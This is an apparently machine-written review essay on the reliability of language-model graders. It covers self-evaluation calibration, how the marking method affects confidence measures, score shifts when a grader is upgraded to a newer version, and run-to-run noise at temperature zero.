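Another possibility is that the model simply began giving itself lower scores. A base model that gives itself 8 out of 9 for nearly everything is overconfident by any grader's standard, and lowering all its self-scores by the same amount would improve its calibration to all three graders without making it better at telling good answers from bad. If this is what happened, the improvement should be largest under the strictest grader and smallest under the most lenient. Judging by their quality scores, Claude is the strictest of the three on every benchmark and Gemini the most lenient, and the gains in the table follow that order on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard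 and WildBench. On WildBench, for example, the gain is 0.134 under Claude, 0.105 under GPT-5.4 and 0.096 under Gemini. On HelpSteer2, however, the gain is largest under GPT-5.4.

Lower self-scores alone can't explain SEE's advantage under GPT-5.4, the grader used in training. SEE stayed accurate for answers with very low and very high GPT-5.4 scores, which a uniform reduction wouldn't achieve. In the Anki example, the model also raised its self-scores for complexity and verbosity while lowering those for helpfulness and correctness. For Claude and Gemini, only the average is available, and it could come largely from reduced overconfidence. A fairer baseline would shift the base model's self-scores for each attribute by the constant that best fits each grader. Any lead SEE kept over that baseline would have to come from judging individual answers.

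The graders may also give similar scores for reasons unrelated to quality. If Claude and Gemini received the same human-scored examples as GPT-5.4, all three were fitting their scores to the same human ratings on HelpSteer2. This can't explain the gains on the other three benchmarks, which have no such ratings. But large models also learn from much of the same text, and may well all give higher scores to certain formats or a confident tone.

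Zhang and colleagues don't report how closely the three graders agree, although they have all three sets of scores for the same answers and could compute it without further grading. Agreement matters because a model that copied GPT-5.4's scores perfectly would be calibrated to Claude exactly as well as GPT-5.4 is. If GPT-5.4's calibration to Claude were 0.69 on HelpSteer2, SEE's 0.670 would be about as high as a copy of GPT-5.4 could get, and the "transfer" would just be the overlap between the two graders. If it were only 0.60, SEE would be closer to Claude than the grader it was fitted to, which would be evidence that it had learned something more general.

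Training a second model against Claude would help too. SEE's calibration to Claude may be lower because Claude's scores are hard for any small model to predict, or because SEE fitted the model to GPT-5.4, and nobody can yet separate these explanations. If one model were trained against each grader and every model were tested against every grader, a model fitted to its own grader would do better than the other models on that grader. The experiment would need several runs of each model, because the differences are often smaller than 0.05.

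### Does a model know its own answers best?

If a model has special insight into its own work, as the word "self-evaluation" suggests, that insight should help under any grader, because it would be knowledge about the answer rather than about GPT-5.4. Xiao and colleagues tested for such insight by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own correctness and each other's on MMLU.

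When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more, as it gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%. To remove that advantage, they hid the answers and asked each model to predict success from the question alone. Llama then predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy.

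That tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama gets about 78% of the questions right and always predicting "correct" would do just as well as either model. Both models may have learned little from the question, in which case the comparison couldn't reveal any private knowledge.

The results with AUROC are more convincing because a predictor can't raise its AUROC by always giving the same reply. On this measure, training on many models' mistakes helped more than being the model that made them. Qwen3-8B trained on the records of eight models, including its own, reached 0.867 when judging its own answers, against 0.835 when trained on its own record alone. On answers from Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, it reached 0.876, against 0.853 for a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini. It also reached 0.849 on Llama3-70B's answers, against 0.584 for Llama3-70B itself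 without training, despite being about a ninth of the size.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either the model's own internal state before it answered or the states of other models reading the same question. Over whole datasets, the model's own state gave no consistent advantage. But pairs of the three models they studied were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, which makes one model's state a good stand-in for another's. When they looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own state did better in all nine factual comparisons, by around 5%, but still gave no advantage in mathematics. They suggest that the internal state reflects whether the model has managed to recall a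 particular fact.

So a model may have a little private knowledge of itself, but its statements about itself don't necessarily draw on it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would give in to pushback or misuse a tool. A model's answers predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves did. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but the improvement didn't carry over broadly, and the training also changed the behaviour being predicted.

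These experiments make it likely that SEE taught Qwen ordinary grading, which Qwen applies to its own answers. They don't settle the question, because none of them used open-ended answers scored for quality. If Qwen did learn ordinary grading, one small model trained on GPT-5.4's scores could grade answers from many models. Its usefulness under another grader would depend on how similar that grader is to GPT-5.4, and very little on who wrote the answer.

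### When the grader decides what is correct

Like a predicted score, a stated probability of being correct can depend on the grader, because the answers must be marked before anyone can check it. Outside multiple-choice tests and arithmetic, a program or a grader usually marks them.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared eight measures of a model's confidence across four models and four question-answering datasets. They marked the same answers with seven methods, ranging from counting words shared with a reference answer to asking a grader model. The ranking of the confidence measures changed with the marking method.

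Santilli and colleagues prove that marking errors unrelated to the confidence measure make AUROC noisier and may pull it towards 0.5, but give no measure an unfair advantage. Errors can favour a measure unfairly when both depend on the same thing, such as the length of the answer. A common confidence measure multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so long answers look uncertain. Marking by word overlap with a short reference also penalises long answers, even correct ones, so the measure's AUROC rises because it matches the marking method's mistakes. Using answer length itself as the confidence measure did quite well under overlap-based marking, but came last when graders did the marking.

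Santilli and colleagues also had people mark 450 answers, with four people on each. Model graders agreed with these people better than the other marking methods did, so the paper recommends using them to mark answers. It also warns against using the same model as the grader and as part of the confidence measure, since their errors would then be related. Testing SEE with GPT-5.4 as the grader is an extreme case of this, because the training rewards the model for predicting GPT-5.4's mistakes. Claude and Gemini are a better check, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ from GPT-5.4's.

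The choice of marking method can also affect which confidence scores a developer uses. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had two models answer short factual questions and state a confidence for each answer. They compared four rules: use the stated confidence as it is, adjust it with one of two standard correction curves, or give every answer the same confidence. A program marked the answers by checking for an exact match with reference answers, and the researchers kept the rule with the best Brier score for each model and dataset. On 141 new answers, the chosen rules beat the raw confidence by 0.239 when the program did the marking, but were worse by 0.103 when humans did.

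They explain the reversal with a short identity. Let $p_{ai}$ and $p_{bi}$ be the confidence that rules $a$ and $b$ give to answer $i$, let $Y_i$ be the human mark and $s_i$ the automatic one, and let $w_i$ be the weight of the answer. If $\Delta$ is the Brier score of rule $a$ minus that of rule $b$, then switching from human to automatic marks changes it by

$$\Delta_s - \Delta_Y = -2\sum_i w_i\,(p_{ai} - p_{bi})(s_i - Y_i)$$

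A marking error therefore matters in proportion to how much the two rules disagree. In one case from the study, the model gave a correct answer that didn't match the reference wording. The raw confidence was 1.00 and the adjusted confidence was 0.72. Marking the answer wrong moves the comparison by 0.56 in favour of the adjusted rule, before weighting. The program marked 42% of the correct answers wrong and never accepted a wrong one, so all its errors favoured whichever rule was less confident. With a cut-off of 0.8, switching from the raw confidence to the chosen rules would block 57.4 more correct answers and 7.8 more wrong ones per 100 answers.

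On a fresh set of questions, the human marks again went against the chosen rule, but only by 0.017, which could be chance. The grader in this case was an exact-match program, one of the crudest marking methods. All the language-model graders that Feng and colleagues tried picked the same rule as the human markers on the pooled answers from the first study. They went wrong on some smaller groups of answers, where the form of the verdict seemed to matter more than the choice of model. With a five-point scale, the grader's systematic errors favored the opposite of the human preference in 29 of 48 comparisons for DeepSeek's model and 21 for MiniMax's. When the grader only had to name a type of error, which a fixed table converted into a score, this happened in 4 comparisons for each model.

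Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, found that inaccurate marking lowers the scores of the best confidence measures most, because those scores start highest. They ranked seven measures using both human and automatic marks. With accurate automatic marking, the measure ranked best by human marks came between first and third place on average. With poor marking, it often came between fourth and sixth. They also surveyed 67 papers on confidence in text generation and found that 61 used automatic marking, but only 14 of those had checked it against people. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, did make this check, and its grader agreed with a human on 96.5% of 200 answers.

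*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) proposes combining the verdicts of several graders. Feng and colleagues object that averaging can't remove an error that all the graders share. They collected 26 answers that were factually correct but missing from the reference list. Graders that saw only the list gave these answers about 0.3 out of 1 on average, while graders that also saw relevant facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

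The same study shows that two graders can agree closely and still be wrong. With two prompts that relied on the reference list, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra gave scores that differed by about 0.02 on average. But with the same prompts, DeepSeek scored correct answers about 0.16 too low. Terra probably made many of the same mistakes, but this isn't certain because it declined to score some of the answers.

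The main gap in the evidence for SEE is the lack of human ratings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all their evaluators are language models and that the results show transfer between graders, not agreement with people. Having people rate a few hundred of SEE's own answers on the same five attributes could show whether the self-scores also moved closer to human judgement, or only closer to what GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini have in common.

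## What changes when a grader is replaced by a newer version?

A team that stays with one developer still has to change graders when a new version comes out and the old one is retired. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested several upgrades and found that some newer versions were more lenient, contrary to what they describe as a common assumption that newer versions will be stricter. One newer version gave nearly every item the same score.

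### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a grader as a function that turns an item $x$ into a score:

$$s_v(x) = g_v\left(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\right)$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of assessments of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. Version $v$ of the grader multiplies each assessment by a weight ($w_v$), sums the results, adds an offset ($b_v$) and converts the total into a final score with an increasing map ($g_v$). An upgrade can change the weights, the offset or the map.

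In the made-up example below, the old grader gives soundness and novelty equal weight.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | After an origin change | After an order change | After a resolution change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

An origin change shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. If every score rises by one point, for example, adding 1 to the old scores gives the new ones.

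In an order change, the new version weights the criteria differently. Here it counts novelty three times as much as soundness, which puts B ahead of A. In general, no formula based on the old scores can reproduce the new ones. A fourth proposal with 6 for soundness and 8 for novelty would have had an old score of 7, the same as A, but its new score would be 7.5, while A's is 6. The only way to get the new scores is to run the new grader.

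In a resolution change, the map becomes almost flat, so all three proposals round to 6. The grader may still assess the criteria differently for each proposal, but the final scores no longer show those differences.

Because we can't observe how a grader assesses each criterion or how much weight it gives each one, an experiment can show which kind of change took place, but not which criterion gained or lost weight.

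### The proposals and the graders

Zhang and Yang used 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026, along with human reviewers' scores and the defects they had identified. Of these, 48 formed an *anchor set*, a fixed set of items that both the old and the new grader score so that the two can be compared. It had 12 clean proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300 formed a pool closer to what a grader would be given in practice.

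The main comparison covered three pairs of open-weight graders: Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Google's Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2 from the French company Mistral. The researchers kept each grader's parameter files fixed. Model size stayed the same within the Qwen and Mistral pairs, but Gemma grew from 27 to 31 billion parameters.

Zhang and Yang collected 14,882 grader calls, 13,646 from open-weight models and the rest from commercial interfaces. They preregistered the study in six stages, fixing the prompts, measures and analysis code for each stage before generating any scores, and logged 17 amendments. Some later analyses are exploratory, and they set the thresholds for their proposed audit after seeing much of the data.

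### Three upgrades with different results

The table gives shifts in standard deviations (SD) of the scores across proposals. "Separation" is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, divided by the spread within those groups. "Turnover" is the share of the top 30% of proposals that changes.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchors | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.65 SD more lenient |
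| Shift on pool | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Separation | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Turnover after upgrade | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Turnover when rerunning the old version | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Turnover when rerunning the new version | 29% | 11% | 3% |

Qwen's version change comes closest to a pure origin change, in which all scores shift by the same amount. The newer version was more lenient than the older one by about the same amount on the anchors and the pool. It also separated clean proposals from flawed ones better.

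Gemma's average shift is less certain. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on the anchors, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the eleven outcomes tested. On the pool, the average shift was small enough to be due to chance, but it combines large shifts in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they rated highest.

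Mistral-Small 3.2 had a resolution failure, in which 93% of its pool scores were identical. It still produced properly formatted output and wrote a different justification for each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones, which its predecessor had not done. The failure occurred when it turned its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the spread of anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53 points, still below the old version's 0.94. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, made little difference.

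The top-30% figures need a baseline, because a grader's scores vary somewhat when it scores the same proposals again. Picking 30% of the proposals at random would give a turnover of 70%, so Mistral's 59% is not far from chance. But even the old Mistral version had a turnover of 38% when rerun. The new version's turnover was 3% because most of its scores were tied and a fixed tie-breaking rule picked mostly the same proposals both times, so the low figure doesn't show that it was reliable.

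Zhang and Yang calculate that the upgrades added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral, compared with the average from rerunning each version. But subtracting the averages in the table gives about 11, 22 and 39. Their figures imply turnovers of 38%, 52% and 34% after the upgrades, consistent with the 34–52% range they report in another analysis. All three upgrades added turnover by either calculation, but the amount is uncertain for Gemma and Mistral.

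Across the whole pool, the old and new versions of each grader also agreed less on rankings than each version did with its own rerun. On Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the two Qwen versions scored 0.61 with each other and at least 0.68 with their own reruns. The gap was much clearer for Gemma, at 0.51 and at least 0.70.

A change in ranking can also be an improvement. Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five graders. A team that kept Gemma 3 for consistency would have used a grader that agreed less with the reviewers.

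These results also depend on the material being graded. Zhang and Yang had all six graders review 48 short Python programs, half of which contained a deliberate bug. Qwen's shift towards leniency nearly disappeared, at 0.08 SD. Mistral-Small 3.2 was 0.79 SD more lenient than its predecessor, but its scores didn't collapse onto a single value, and the most common score made up only 31% of the total.

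### Giving both versions the same facts

A newer model has learned from more recent text, so the two versions might disagree because they have different background knowledge. If so, giving both the same facts should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang had a third model, Microsoft's phi-4, extract neutral facts from each proposal. For a plan to adapt a reinforcement learning algorithm to a simpler kind of decision problem, the facts included the algorithm's name and the four datasets for testing it. As a placebo, the graders got general statements about reinforcement learning, with nothing specific to the proposal.

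| Gap between versions | No added text | Real facts | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.32 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Gemma | 0.26 SD | 0.23 SD | 0.15 SD |

The placebo closed more of the gap than the real facts did, although the difference could be due to chance. Any effect of the facts therefore seems to come from adding a block of text to the prompt rather than from its content.

This rules out only a narrow version of the knowledge explanation. The facts covered about 5% of the defects that reviewers identified, by a rough word-matching measure, so the graders may not have received the information that mattered most. Zhang and Yang also tried short lists of defects, which covered 29%. These lists reduced the gap by 0.33 SD for Qwen but hardly changed it for Gemma. A preregistered repeat with Mistral found no effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.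 Nobody has tried the experiment with facts chosen by experts.

The written justifications suggest that the versions often assess proposals differently. Zhang and Yang had a DeepSeek model compare the old and new justifications. Among proposals whose scores moved by at least one point, the two versions made essentially the same assessment in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other cases, the newer version cited different defects. The simple model above doesn't account for this, because it assumes that both versions start from the same criterion assessments. These results are only suggestive, since no human checked the DeepSeek model's work.

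### Rescaling the old scores

If two versions of a grader differed only by a constant offset or a scaling factor, a linear formula could convert old scores into new ones. Zhang and Yang fitted $s_{\text{new}} \approx \gamma s_{\text{old}} + \delta$ to 24 anchors and required it to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. The formula failed this test for both Qwen and Gemma. Gemma 3 had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate the slope reliably. The fitted slope for Gemma was 2.5, and the conversion made the gap many times larger.

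Fitting the line to a random sample of the pool worked better for Qwen. With 80 proposals, it typically removed 81% of the average gap for Qwen but only 25% for Gemma.

Even a line fitted to all 220 proposals in this analysis did little to bring individual old and new scores into agreement. It reduced the standard deviation of the gaps between them from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. Zhang and Yang take this as evidence that the versions rank proposals differently.

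That argument is much stronger for Gemma than for Qwen. When the researchers scored the pool a second time, Gemma's gaps for individual proposals were fairly consistent, with a reliability of 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qwen's reliability was only 0.25, so most of the variation in its gaps was noise that no formula could have removed.

Gemma's change of direction, stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, rules out a constant shift. Contrary to their claim, a global rescaling could still represent it, because stretching the scale would also lower the scores of weak proposals and raise those of strong ones. The drop in rank agreement is better evidence that the order changed, because stretching a scale doesn't alter the ranking.

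### An audit before switching

Zhang and Yang propose having both versions of the grader score a small anchor set before the new one takes over. This takes about 200 calls, roughly enough for two graders to score 48 anchors twice. The audit consists of three questions, answered in order.

| Question | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores still distinguish items? | More than half of the scores are on one value, or separation is below 0.30 | Do not use the new grader |
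| Has the ranking changed? | The versions agree with each other less than each agrees with its own rerun | Rescore everything, or keep the old grader |
| Has only the level changed? | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions differ | Rescale the old scores using the anchors |

The order of the questions matters because a grader's average score doesn't show how well it ranks proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2's scores are nearly useless for ranking, but someone looking only at the average could think it was just a more lenient grader whose scores need rescaling.

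The share of scores on one value is a more dependable sign of a collapse than separation is. Mistral's separation of 0.24 was close to the 0.30 threshold, and when Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, it fell below the threshold only 51% of the time. About 24 anchors were enough to reach the same verdict for Qwen and Gemma, if the set included both clean and flawed items. With eight anchors chosen at random, the researchers couldn't calculate separation in 62% of samples.

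The audit's second question is harder to apply than it appears in the table. Rank agreement between versions was lower than each version's agreement with itself for all three open-weight upgrades, including Qwen, which Zhang and Yang treat as mainly an origin change. Applied literally, the audit would end in rescoring for Qwen before reaching the third question. The rule needs a minimum size for a change in ranking, or it will flag even small ones.

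An anchor set can also give an inaccurate estimate of a shift's size. Gemma's shift was 0.30 SD on the anchors but 0.11 SD on the pool. The code-review results also differed so much from those for proposals that a team grading several kinds of material would need an anchor set for each.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5

After fixing the thresholds, Zhang and Yang tested them on two pairs of commercial graders. One pair was the GPT-5.4 snapshot of 5 March 2026 and the GPT-5.5 snapshot of 23 April 2026. This upgrade matters for self-evaluation because SEE used GPT-5.4 as its training grader.

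GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. On the 48 anchors, the average score fell from 5.96 to 5.25, a shift of 0.45 SD. On 220 proposals from the pool, the shift was 0.73 SD, so this time the anchors understated the change. With an acceptance cut-off of 6, the two versions disagreed on whether to accept 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the pool. GPT-5.5 still separated clean from flawed proposals well (3.11, against 3.52 for GPT-5.4).

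Zhang and Yang conclude that the audit correctly recommended rescaling. A conversion fitted to the anchors reduced disagreement on the pool from 33% to 19%. But the rule they had fixed in advance checked only separation and accept-or-reject decisions. Checking rankings as well would have led to a different recommendation, because the two versions' rank agreement with each other on the anchors was 0.85, lower than GPT-5.4's agreement with its own reruns (0.89) and GPT-5.5's with its own (0.92). Rescaling can't undo changes in ranking, and on the pool, 27% of the top 30% changed after the upgrade, compared with 18% when GPT-5.5 scored the same proposals twice.

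The other pair was DeepSeek's v4-flash and its more capable v4-pro. The v4-pro model was 0.42 SD more lenient on the same anchors and separated clean from flawed proposals slightly better. It is a larger model rather than a later version, and Zhang and Yang didn't repeat the comparison on the pool.

The GPT result suggests that self-scores fitted to GPT-5.4 could look too high under GPT-5.5 on similar material. If GPT-5.5 scored every attribute in the SEE experiment 0.7 points lower than GPT-5.4 did, about the same as the drop on the anchors, SEE's typical error on HelpSteer2 could rise from 1.3 to as much as 2.0 points. That would lower its calibration from 0.73 to about 0.60. This would mainly affect uses that depend on absolute scores, such as withholding weak answers, rather than picking the best draft.

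Neither Zhang and Yang nor the developers of SEE have tested this. The shift may not carry over from research proposals to chat answers, just as Qwen's did not carry over to code. GPT-5.4 also received human-scored examples for some SEE prompts, and the same examples might keep GPT-5.5 on a similar scoring scale. A direct test would only require GPT-5.5 to score a few hundred of SEE's saved answers, with no new training.

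### Upgrades in other kinds of grading

Newer models aren't consistently stricter or more lenient when grading essays, either. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered, single-author study, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve graders score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Strictness changed significantly between the older and newer model in all five pairs studied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite.

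Sonnet 4.6, one of the held-out graders for SEE, was the strictest of the twelve on these essays. Its low scores for SEE's answers may therefore reflect the version as much as the developer. But its strictness also depends on the material. On four sets of English essays, it was on average slightly more lenient than Sonnet 4.5, though those results were sensitive to the wording of the rubric.

Sunkavalli also tested a simple repair, which adjusts each version's average to match human scores on 100 essays. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the average score would fall by 133 points without any change in the students' writing. The adjustment removed this false decline almost completely. Having both versions score the same 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. These checks need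 scores from the old version, so it helps to collect them early. Sunkavalli lost access to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

The average adjustment still left large errors for individual essays. With 100 human-scored essays, it reduced the graders' typical error from 191 to 160 points. It corrected the overall level of the scores but not the disagreements about which essays were better.

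*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) examined these individual disagreements in search evaluation. Graders rated how relevant a passage was to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared the ratings with human labels. Newer versions did not consistently match the human labels better. With a prompt that asked for a single overall rating, GPT-4o Mini matched 56% of the labels on one dataset, while GPT-5 Mini matched only 36%. With a rubric of separate questions for each query, the same upgrade raised the match from 39% to 45%.

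Yu and colleagues call it a regression when the older version of a grader matches the human label and the newer one doesn't. With the single-rating prompt, the regression rate was 28.0% from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini and 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. They describe the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct labels, but it has to be a share of all the passages. GPT-4o Mini was right about 58% of the time over both datasets, so losing 28% of its correct labels would lower accuracy by only 16 points, but accuracy fell by about 21. GPT-5 Mini therefore mislabeled nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had labeled correctly.

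Regressions also happen when the overall result improves. Llama 3.1 matched far more human labels than Llama 3, but it got 6.7% of passages wrong that the older version had got right.

### When an upgrade makes no significant difference

Yang and colleagues found much less change, partly because they asked a different question. They tested whether each upgrade made graders better at picking the preferred answer from a pair. They compared neighbouring models in two series on three datasets, for a total of 18 tests. One series was Qwen3 in four sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other was four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax, M2 to M2.7.

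After a correction for the number of tests, only two changes in accuracy were significant, both for the step from Qwen3-1.7B to 4B. Accuracy rose from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, and it also rose on human preferences from Chatbot Arena. None of the MiniMax releases differed significantly from the one before, and accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points. On PandaLM, a broader set of answer pairs, even going from the smallest Qwen3 to the largest did not improve accuracy (77.9% against 76.9%).

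These results are compatible with the large shifts that Zhang and Yang found. In a pairwise comparison, a grader that becomes stricter with both answers still picks the same winner, so an origin change doesn't show up. The significance test also measures only the balance of gains and losses. If a new version corrected 50 of the old one's mistakes and made 50 new ones, accuracy would stay the same even though 100 verdicts had changed. The MiniMax results are therefore evidence that the versions are similarly accurate, but not that they give similar verdicts.

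The more accurate graders were also less biased. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict 32% of the time, while the MiniMax graders did so 12–15% of the time. A measure of bias towards longer answers, based on adding harmless filler text, was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax. However, the newest MiniMax release, M2.7, had an order bias of 14.7%, at the top of its family's range. Yang and colleagues measured these biases only on LLMBar.

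### Old graders and newer answers

Keeping the old grader avoids all these shifts, but the models it grades keep changing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using graders given extra training on example verdicts. They sorted nine answer-writing models into a weaker, mostly older group and a stronger, mostly newer one. On competition mathematics, the weaker models solved 17–26% of problems and the stronger ones 42–50%. In each test, the grader received one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the better one.

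After training on the weaker models' answers, accuracy on the stronger models' answers fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across all nine combinations of grader and training method. This drop alone doesn't prove that the graders were out of date, because a stronger model's mistakes may be harder for any grader to spot.

Comparing graders on the same test answers avoids that problem. Graders trained on the stronger models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on such answers than graders trained on the weaker models' answers, so newer training data helped in every case, though sometimes very little. The retrained graders also remained usable on the weaker models' answers, where their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points below the old graders' to 2.1 points above.

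Retraining the grader from scratch may not be necessary. Singh and colleagues tested a shorter alternative with one training method, giving three old graders further training on the stronger models' answers. Two came within a point of a fully retrained grader, and the third was still 3.3 points behind. All of this evidence comes from fairly small graders with specialised training and questions that have a known answer, so it may not apply to a general model like GPT-5.4 grading open-ended requests.

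### Do human ratings stay the same?

Both the audit and Sunkavalli's repair rely on human judgements, which can also change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds also included the same human-written idea, and participants were not told that it would return. Their ratings of this idea had a reliability of only 0.59, where 1 means everyone gave the same score both times.

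The evidence for a general drift is weak, despite the paper's title. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, and participants continued to give criteria such as originality and clarity similar importance. There is clearer evidence that individual ratings are noisy. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could confidently treat it as a real change of opinion.

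Between the rounds, Zhang, Wang and Chen adjusted a language-model grader to match the first set of human ratings, then used it to choose ideas for the second round. The apparent improvement disappeared when they corrected for the change in the repeated idea's ratings. That correction was uncertain, so the adjusted grader may have helped by an amount too small for the study to detect. Averaging several people's ratings of each item in an anchor set would reduce noise in the human scores. With only one rating per item, a new grader could look wrong because the human score had changed.

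## How does a change of grader compare with a grader's own noise?

Zhang and Yang reran each version of their graders because even an unchanged grader can score the same item differently the second time. Setting the sampling temperature to zero removes the deliberate part of this randomness by making the model always choose the most probable word. Identical requests should then get identical verdicts, but in practice they sometimes get different ones.

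### Why temperature zero isn't enough

The usual explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. A machine that kept three significant digits would get 1,000 from (1,000 + 4) + 4, but 1,010 from 1,000 + (4 + 4).

Rounding alone wouldn't cause differences between runs if the additions always happened in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an argument by the company Thinking Machines Lab that the order depends on other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches, and the graphics chip may split up its sums differently when the batch size changes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small errors spread through the model's layers until they affect the output.

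Most tiny numerical errors have no visible effect. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that such an error changes the next word only if two candidates have almost the same probability, but after that the rest of the text can diverge. A grader that writes an explanation before its verdict has many chances to diverge this way, and the verdict on two similar answers may itself be a near-tie.

Other possible causes of noise include batching and hardware. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each word through only a few of their sub-networks. According to *DiFR* (2025), the choice of sub-networks can depend on what else is in the batch, and real services often use several types of chip. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type and number of chips and the numerical precision all affect a model's answers.

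People who run an open-weight grader themselves can remove the batch effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of the SGLang serving program in which the model's sums don't depend on the batch. Users of a commercial grader can't see how the provider handles batches, routing or hardware.

### Ten runs of four graders

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how much graders vary at temperature zero. Ayyagari, who works at Google, ran four graders on Google's cloud platform: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Ten models, including two of the graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5), answered every question once. Each grader then judged the same answers ten times, so only the grader could vary. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval (805 prompts), the grader compared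 each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. On MT-Bench, it scored each answer from 1 to 10.

The experiment measured the size of the variation but did not identify its cause. Ayyagari lists batching, routing and hardware as possible causes but could not test them from outside the platform.

The *flip rate* is the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts on the same item. If seven of the ten runs give one answer and three give the other, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs differ, so the flip rate is 47%. The table shows the average over all items. For MT-Bench, the verdict is which of two models scored higher on a first-turn question, or that they tied.

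| Flip rate | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed | 14.7% |

Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and its flip rate on those was about 40%. We can learn little about Gemini from the 40%, because any item with two different verdicts must have a flip rate between 20% (one dissenting run out of ten) and 56% (an even split). All four graders averaged 34–40% on the items where they changed their verdicts. They differ in how often they did so, which for Haiku was on only about 19 of 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons.

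Ayyagari didn't switch off caching, which lets a platform return a stored reply to a repeated request, so all the flip rates are lower bounds. Haiku would look steadier than it is if the platform cached more of its replies than of the other graders' replies. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allows, which could have made its verdicts more or less stable.

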